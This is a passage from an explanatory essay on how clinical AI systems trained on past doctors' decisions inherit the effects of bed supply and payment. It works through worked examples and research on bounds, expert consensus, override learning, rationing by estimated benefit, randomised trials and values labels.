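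Narrower bounds require a limit on how much the hidden factor matters. Suppose the researcher assumes that it changes the odds of admission by at most a factor of four in either direction. Doctors admitted half of these patients, so each patient's real chance of admission is between 20 and 80 percent, and each admitted patient stands for between 1.25 and 5 of the 200. Weighting the deaths by 1.25 and then by 5 puts mortality between 10.6 and 42.5 percent if everyone is admitted, and between 8.75 and 35 percent if everyone goes home. These ranges contain the true figures, 12.5 and 20 percent, but overlap so much that the researcher still cannot tell which policy is better. The researcher also cannot determine from the data whether four is the right factor.

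In 2018, Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou proposed a way to choose a policy from such ranges. Their method compares each candidate with current practice under the worst case for the hidden factor, and picks the one that does best. If the hidden factor could have a large effect, the method keeps to current practice. This is prudent when current practice is reasonable, but if current practice followed the supply of beds, it preserves the influence of that supply.

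An instrument can narrow the range without a guess about how strong the hidden factor is. In 2021 Hongming Pu and Bo Zhang described a method that considers every treatment effect compatible with a valid instrument and chooses the rule with the smallest loss in the worst case. They applied it to deciding which mothers should travel to a hospital with high-level neonatal intensive care to deliver a premature baby. Grieve and colleagues' estimates also imply a rule. They predict that transfer lowers mortality by more than 10 percentage points for patients aged 60 or over with a warning score above 7, and raises it for younger patients with a score below 4. The intervals are wide, so Grieve and colleagues sensibly recommend testing the rule further before anyone uses it.

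Even a well-estimated effect may not apply where supply is different. Suppose a third hospital, C, admits everyone above 0.6. C has 200 more admissions than B and 8 fewer deaths, a benefit of 4 points per extra admission, compared with 2 points when A is compared with B. The treatment and the patients are the same in both comparisons. The averages differ because A used its extra beds to admit 200 more people than C, and those people had nothing to gain from admission.

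## How should a system be trained when past decisions followed supply?

Developers should train the system on good estimates of benefit where they exist. For most decisions, estimates don't exist or are as uncertain as those for intensive care, so developers will continue to train systems on what doctors did. They can choose which doctors to learn from, adjust for the supply those doctors faced, or use estimated benefit to move the system away from past practice. Each option can remove some of the influence of supply, but developers can't learn from decisions alone at what point patients begin to benefit.

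### Choosing the teachers

An obvious first step is to learn only from the best doctors. The Stanford group that developed OrderRex tried this with hospital records from 2010 to 2013. For each of 1,822 clinicians, they compared the number of patients who died within 30 days with the expected number. They classed 397 clinicians as low-mortality and 110 as high-mortality. After matching patients on recorded characteristics, they trained the recommender separately on patients of the low-mortality clinicians, the high-mortality clinicians, and all clinicians.

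Training on the crowd worked better than training on the low-mortality clinicians. Across six common admission diagnoses, the researchers checked how well each version's suggestions agreed with clinical guidelines. The version trained on the crowd had an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for the version trained on low-mortality clinicians and 0.65 to 0.77 for the hospital's hand-written order lists. The crowd version also scored higher, 0.91 to 0.87, at predicting the orders for patients who had done better than expected.

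This comparison is weaker evidence against selecting teachers than it looks. The crowd version learned from 5,230 patients and the low-mortality version from 1,046, so some of the crowd version's advantage may come from having more data. Teams treat hospital patients, so one clinician's mortality score partly reflects colleagues' work. Agreement with guidelines is also a weak test for supply-sensitive care, because few guidelines cover it.

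Choosing teachers by mortality can also favour those with the most beds. In the running example, hospital A has 8 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients than hospital B, so a developer who wanted the safer teacher would choose A. The system would then learn to admit 300 people who gain nothing. Hospital C, which admits everyone above 0.6, has as few deaths as A with 200 fewer admissions, but a developer who looks only at deaths cannot distinguish them. Also counting admissions would help, provided the hospitals' patients are alike and somebody decides how many admissions are worth making to prevent a death.

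Choosing which experts a system learns from cannot remove a habit that all of them share. *Inpatient Clinical Order Patterns Machine-Learned From Teaching Versus Attending-Only Medical Services* (2018) compared what a recommender learned from teams that include trainees with what it learned from senior doctors working without them. The two sets of orders differed somewhat, but the top suggestions were similar and agreed with guidelines. Both groups may have been following the evidence, but two services that drew on the same beds and customs would also converge.

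### Keeping only what experts agree on

Another approach is to discard decisions that most clinicians would reject. Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, did this with records of 4,488 intensive-care patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis. They first used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a goal from all the doctors' decisions. Then they scored each patient's treatment by how far it fell short of that goal:

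*C* = exp[(1/*n*) Σₜ (*r*ₜ − *r*ₜ\*)]

Here *n* is the number of decisions, *r*ₜ is the expected reward of what the doctor did at step *t*, and *r*ₜ\* is the expected reward of the best available action. A patient whose doctors always chose the best action scores 1. If the expected reward of one of three decisions was 0.3 below the best available and the other two matched the best, the score is e^−0.1, about 0.90. The researchers dropped the half of patients with the lowest scores and inferred the goal again from the rest.

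The new treatment policy earned more reward for patients with low blood pressure generally. In sepsis, the gains were uneven, and larger for Black patients than for White patients. This may mean that Black patients had more often received treatment that most doctors would reject. The reward is inferred from doctors' decisions, so a higher reward does not show that anyone would live longer. All the records also came from one Boston hospital, so that hospital's customs would count as consensus.

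If A supplies three quarters of the records in the example of the two imaginary hospitals, the majority decision for everyone between 0.4 and 0.8 is admission. A filter that drops minority decisions would remove B's discharges in that band and raise the model's score there from 0.75 to 1. The model would be just as wrong about the 300 people between 0.4 and 0.7, and more certain. The filter would also remove the disagreement between the hospitals that made it possible to estimate the benefit of admission.

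De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, use agreement more cautiously. They train a model to predict experts' decisions and look for cases where it predicts a decision with at least 95 percent probability. They then check that this high probability does not depend on just one or two experts, by calculating how much the prediction would change if any one expert's cases counted for slightly more. They use the experts' decision as the label where many experts agree, and the recorded outcome everywhere else.

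A test of this approach used 46,544 calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county's model predicted whether a child would be removed from home, an outcome that misses children at risk whose families could be helped in other ways. A model trained on the combined label found more of the cases in which social workers later confirmed the allegation or offered the family services, and it predicted removals about as well. Experts' decisions can therefore contain information about need that a convenient outcome leaves out.

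In the example of hospitals A and B, this method would rely on the doctors' decisions below 0.4 and above 0.8, where both hospitals agree and are right. Between 0.4 and 0.8, where they disagree, it would use outcomes instead. This is the right approach, although the developer still has to account for the effect of treatment on the outcomes.

Experts may agree because they share a habit rather than because they are right, and De-Arteaga and colleagues accept that nobody can tell which from the decisions alone. They simulated 20 triage experts with various faults, using real patients' vital signs. When every expert wrongly turned away 80 percent of the women who needed priority, the label combining expert decisions with outcomes still did slightly better than outcomes alone, with an AUC of 0.807 against 0.795, because the bias was not consistent enough to count as agreement. When every expert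 turned away all women, the AUC fell to 0.602.

Supply can make doctors' decisions either mixed or consistent. If a ward is full only on some evenings, its decisions will be mixed, and the method would ignore them. A permanent shortage is more dangerous. If a hospital has so few beds that it sends home nearly everyone with moderate heart failure, the method would mistake the effect of the shortage for expert knowledge. It would also have almost no outcomes from similar patients who were admitted, which it would need to correct the mistake.

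### Recording supply as an input

A developer could instead give the model the number of free beds, the form of payment and the hour of each past decision. When the model advises on a new patient, the developer sets these inputs to the same chosen value *s*\* for everyone and uses

*π*(*t* | *x*, *s*\*)

in place of the average over whatever conditions happened to hold.

The man with heart failure is in a department that admits patients like him whenever a bed is free. A model without the bed count gives him a 0.6 probability of admission, while a model with it gives 1 on an evening with a free bed and 0 otherwise. If the developer always sets the input to "bed free", the man gets the same advice whichever evening he falls ill. Using the same hospital as the input for every patient would similarly remove the gap between the northern and southern districts, where equally ill patients had scores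 of 0.9 and 0.1. Both changes are improvements because they treat similar patients the same way.

Setting the hospital input to A or B only reproduces that hospital's threshold, and averaging the two settings again gives everyone in the disputed band a score of 0.5, so neither approach shows who benefits.

Perhaps the developer could set supply to "no pressure at all". In the doctor's threshold rule from earlier, that means removing the private gain *ν* and the price of capacity *κ*, which leaves

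*hG* > *c*

The doctor now acts whenever the believed benefit exceeds the cost. But *h* and *G* are still the doctor's beliefs, so the correction does not change a local custom based on sincere but mistaken beliefs.

Payment is particularly hard to fix at a neutral value because it has no neutral value. A fee rewards doing more, and a salary or a fixed budget may reward doing less. Changing the insurer in the input may also change the income or state of health that the model infers for the patient, because insurance carries information about both.

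Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, point out that a clinician who sees two similar heart-failure patients in a row, insured under different contracts, will almost certainly treat them the same way. Payment affects treatment more slowly, through what a clinic has built and what its staff have learned to do. A clinic that has always earned money from referrals may never have organised the monitoring needed to start a drug itself. A developer who changed only the insurer in such a clinic's records might see no effect and wrongly conclude that payment had not influenced treatment.

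Recording supply is still worthwhile, mainly because it helps identify decisions that deserve study. If the model's prediction for a patient barely changes between an empty ward and a full one, as should happen with broken hips, bed supply probably had little effect on the decision. If the prediction swings from 1 to 0, the decision was supply-driven, and the developer should look for evidence about whether patients benefit before teaching that decision to anyone.

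### A penalty for leaving past practice

If there is some estimate of benefit, a developer can combine it with past practice. Weisenthal writes the compromise as

choose *π* to maximise E[*U*(*T*, *X*)] − *λD*(*π*, *π*₀)

The weight *λ* determines how heavily the system is penalized for departing from what doctors did. When *λ* is very large, the system imitates them, and when it is zero, the system follows only the estimated benefit. Weisenthal notes that chatbot training similarly rewards good answers and penalizes straying too far from the imitated text.

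For a choice between admission and home, the usual measure of distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) gives a simple answer:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ln(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)) + *b*/*λ*

Here *p*₀ is the share of similar patients whom doctors admitted, *p* is the new probability of admission, and *b* is how much better off the patient would be on the ward. Suppose A supplied three quarters of the records, so *p*₀ is 0.75 for everyone in the disputed band. Admission would leave one patient 1 unit worse off, perhaps through infections caught in hospital, and another 3 units better off.

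| Weight *λ* | Patient who loses 1 unit | Patient who gains 3 units |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

Even a modest use of benefit separates the two patients, which imitation alone could not do. But the result depends on who supplied the records. If B had supplied three quarters of them, a weight of 5 would give the second patient a probability of only 0.38, and that patient would be sent home under a majority rule. If doctors had never admitted anyone similar, *p*₀ would be zero, and no benefit could change the recommendation with this measure of distance.

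Weisenthal finds *λ* hard to choose but observes that clinicians set something like it all the time. For example, a doctor may recommend against a statin that most colleagues would prescribe because the patient wants to avoid side effects at all costs. Weisenthal describes this as setting *λ* to zero, but a positive *λ* would give the same advice if the side effects mattered enough to the patient.

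The weight *λ* on staying close to past practice should probably depend on why that practice deserves trust. Doctors see things that the record leaves out, and a policy close to theirs is easier to evaluate from past data. Both are reasons for a high *λ* where estimates of benefit are uncertain, but neither applies to the part of practice that depended on whether beds were free. Supply-sensitive care has the most uncertain estimates and the least informative past practice, so no single weight suits it. One improvement would be to measure the policy's distance from what doctors did under chosen conditions, such as when a bed was free, instead of from their average behaviour. A developer should also run the system with several weights and show clinicians which patients would get different advice.

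### Learning from clinicians' overrides

Once a system is in use, doctors sometimes reject its advice, and those rejections are another source of training data. Singh and colleagues cite a review in which doctors overrode between 46 and 96 percent of medication alerts. Hospitals usually treat these overrides as a nuisance, but the paper proposes treating each one as a stated preference for one action over another, much like the ratings people give to chatbots' answers.

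In the paper's example, a system recommends that a primary-care clinician start a heart-failure patient on an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that makes hospital stays for heart failure less likely. The clinician refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. This override could mean several things, and the paper sorts overrides into five types so that each type changes a different part of the system.

| Type of override | What happened | What the system should learn |
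|---|---|---|
| Context | The clinician knew something the record lacked | Record more about patients |
| Judgment | The clinician had the same facts and disagreed | Reconsider the recommendation |
| Workflow | There was no time, staff or equipment | Nothing about the best treatment |
| Protocol | A local rule required something else | Record the rule |
| Capability | The clinician lacked the skill or confidence | Offer the clinician support |

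The preference model then takes account of the payment contract and the clinician's skill:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*(*q*)[*R*(*x*, *a*′, *k*) − *R*(*x*, *a*, *k*)]

Here *p* is the probability that the clinician prefers *a*′ to the recommended action *a*, *x* is the patient's condition, *k* is the contract, and *R* is the value of an action. The factor *β*(*q*) rises with the clinician's skill *q*, so the system learns more from skilled clinicians.

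Weighting clinicians' decisions by skill is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians reject the heart-failure drug because they have never prescribed it, and 15 experienced ones accept it. A system that counts them equally will stop recommending the drug. In a simple weighted vote, giving each inexperienced clinician a weight of 0.3 reverses the result, 15 to 10.5. With a weight of 0.5, the rejections win again, 17.5 to 15, so the recommendation depends heavily on measuring skill correctly.

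That measurement is partly circular, because the system rates clinicians as skilled in a field if its own model of good care predicts their decisions well. A doctor who rightly resists a local custom could therefore look incompetent. Singh and colleagues recognise this and propose rejecting any model whose preferred actions are associated with worse outcomes, which brings back all the difficulties of estimating benefit from ordinary records. They also warn that skilled clinicians may share a regional habit, in which case giving them more weight would amplify it. Another problem is that once the system stops recommending something, clinicians have no recommendation to override.

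Their boldest claim is that outcome measurement over time, combined with "aligned financial incentives", is a "necessary condition" for learning what serves patients. Their model contract is ACCESS, a Medicare scheme that pays if a patient reaches a target, such as controlled blood pressure, within a year. Under fee-for-service, they argue, a referral earns money whether or not it helps the patient, so a system trained on overrides learns the wrong lesson, however clever the method.

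Better incentives would probably produce better overrides, but calling them necessary is too strong. The ambulance study estimated a benefit from ordinary Medicare claims, and a randomised trial works under any payment system. Payment for outcomes also creates its own distortions. If the target is a blood pressure below 140, a clinic is paid for bringing one patient from 142 to 138 but not for bringing another from 190 to 150, though the second has probably gained more. The clinic also has a reason to avoid patients unlikely to reach the target. Singh and colleagues themselves imagine an organisation under such a contract whose clinicians learn to refer too few people to cardiologists, while every measure of the system's performance looks good.

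A related problem with the formula is that *R* includes the contract, so the same treatment can be right for a patient under one contract and wrong under another. This may predict what clinicians do, but a patient's need does not depend on who pays. A system meant to serve the patient should use the contract to explain past overrides but leave it out of the goal.

The paper comes from Altitude, a company whose platform operates under outcome-based contracts. It describes validation as underway but reports no results. Its most useful idea, which requires neither the contracts nor the mathematics, is that the system could ask doctors to record the reason for a decision with one click. A reason such as "no bed tonight" would then stay in the record beside the discharge. Doctors can report a full ward this way, but they are much less likely to report a custom they have never noticed.

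### When beds really are short

A doctor who keeps the last bed for a sicker patient has done nothing wrong, and a system that ignored the shortage would give useless advice. A developer can train the model on decisions made under shortage, so that it learns the effects of the shortage along with everything else, or estimate each patient's benefit first and then apply the limit in a separate step that everyone can see.

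In its simplest form, the second approach ranks patients by estimated benefit *b* and admits them until the beds run out. This is the same as admitting everyone for whom

*b* > *μ*

where *μ* is the price of a bed that night. Suppose five patients would gain 12, 9, 8, 3 and 0 units, and there are two beds. The first two get them. If the man with heart failure is the third patient, his record says that he would gain 8 units and that there was no bed. With a third bed, the same estimates would admit him and nobody would need to retrain anything.

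A model trained on the decisions themselves would learn only that patients like him go home. His doctor might take that prediction as medical advice and stop looking for a bed elsewhere. The hospital's managers need to know how many people would have benefited but were turned away, and they would lose that count too.

Some systems already apply the limit on supply separately from the score. Allegheny County can investigate about 40 percent of its hotline calls, and its staff use risk scores to help choose which ones. The care programmes whose software predicted costs also used an explicit cutoff, though their score was faulty. Neither system estimates how much each person would benefit.

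There are three reasons to be cautious about ranking patients by estimated benefit. First, the estimates may be too poor to rank anyone. For intensive care, most of them were compatible with no effect, and a strict ranking would then give beds to the patients whose benefit the model had overestimated most. Second, benefit depends on supply, since a crowded unit may treat everyone worse, so the estimate has to be specific to the ward and the night. Third, the best use of a bed may be to keep it empty for someone who arrives later, which a ranking of the patients now waiting cannot take into account.

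Ranking by benefit is also a moral choice, because it gives severity no weight of its own. An experienced doctor may balance benefit and severity better than a formula does. But the doctor may also take the hospital's fees into account, and nobody outside can check.

The case for separating the two steps seems stronger the more accurately the estimates show their uncertainty. Where two patients' estimated ranges overlap, the system should report that it cannot rank them and leave the choice to a published rule or a doctor. Payment should not enter the second step simply because it influenced past decisions, since a hospital's extra income is not a reason to admit a patient. Bed supply is relevant because a bed given to one patient is unavailable to another.

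### Trials where experts disagree

Randomised trials are the cleanest way to get the missing estimates. In a trial with two equal groups, every patient's chance of each treatment is exactly one half, and that is the probability used in the weighting formula for evaluating policies from old records. Because treatment is assigned at random, no hidden confounder can have influenced the choice. Weisenthal observes that outside a trial, a doctor may not prescribe a drug merely to find out whether it works. Trials are easiest to defend where experts disagree, since nobody can then say which group is getting worse care.

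Supply-driven decisions are good candidates for randomization. If one hospital routinely admits patients whom another sends home, their treatment already depends partly on chance, and nobody learns from it. When two patients have equal claims to the last bed, drawing lots would be fair and would also produce evidence.

The records can show where a trial would be most useful. In the running example, a trial limited to patients between 0.7 and 0.8, whose mortality is 20 percent at home and 12 percent on the ward, would need about 650 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A trial of everyone between 0.4 and 0.8 would need about 5,600 people and would measure only the average difference of 2 percentage points, which is misleading. A developer who knew only that the hospitals disagreed would have to run the larger trial or guess the right range.

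Trials are slow, and their results may not carry over to a hospital with different staff or a different threshold. Doctors may also be unwilling to randomise, since each surgeon can be sure of the right choice even when the profession is divided. And a trial cannot settle every disagreement, because more data about survival would not show whether a patient should value survival over independence. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas that Chandak and colleagues wrote, neither option received more than 70 percent of the physicians' votes.

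### Labelling a system with its values

Some researchers therefore want developers to disclose how a system weighs such choices. The University of Minnesota Consortium's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* announces a proposal by Isaac Kohane, Susan Wolf and others, who observe that some tools may favour saving money while others favour patient autonomy or aggressive treatment. Basu compares the proposed "Values In the Model" labels to nutrition labels. The proposed labels would separate allocative values, which concern how resources are distributed and the business model, from individual-care values such as tolerance of risk.

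That separation matches the two steps of estimating benefit and then rationing. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a label that would report how a system behaved on a library of test cases. The label might show that the system usually agrees with insurers' choices and disagrees with patients', which a hospital would want to know before buying it.

Measuring a model's default values is harder than printing them. In Basu's pilot, GPT-5.2 rated its default advice 4 out of 5 for aggressiveness in the heart case and 3 in the cancer case, so one figure for the whole model would mislead. Asking the model to state its default values before advising raised the number of recommendations that moved the way the patient wanted only from four to five out of eight. Physicians also disagree about which values a decision reflects. When Chandak and colleagues asked eight physicians to relabel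 the options in the study's dilemmas, pairs of them gave the same label only 59 percent of the time.

A developer might go further and let the system adapt. *Data over dialogue* (2025) discusses a proposal for "value-flexible" systems, which would take each patient's values into account, but warns that such systems could harm communication between doctors and patients. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports that Kohane thinks developers can and should tune models to local differences, and that his Human Values Project will test whether this works.

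Tuning a model to local decisions could bring the original problem back. If doctors in a rural district rarely order scans because the nearest scanner is four hours away, a model tuned to their decisions would appear to have learned that the community places little value on scans. It would still give scans little weight after the district bought a scanner. Asking people what they would choose if the scanner were next door would help to separate what they value from what is available.

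A label on the system could mislead by describing an admission threshold learned from hospitals with plenty of beds as a preference for aggressive care. The label would be more informative if it also gave the bed supply, the form of payment and the years behind the training records. Staff at a hospital with few beds could then see that the threshold came from hospitals with more beds than theirs.
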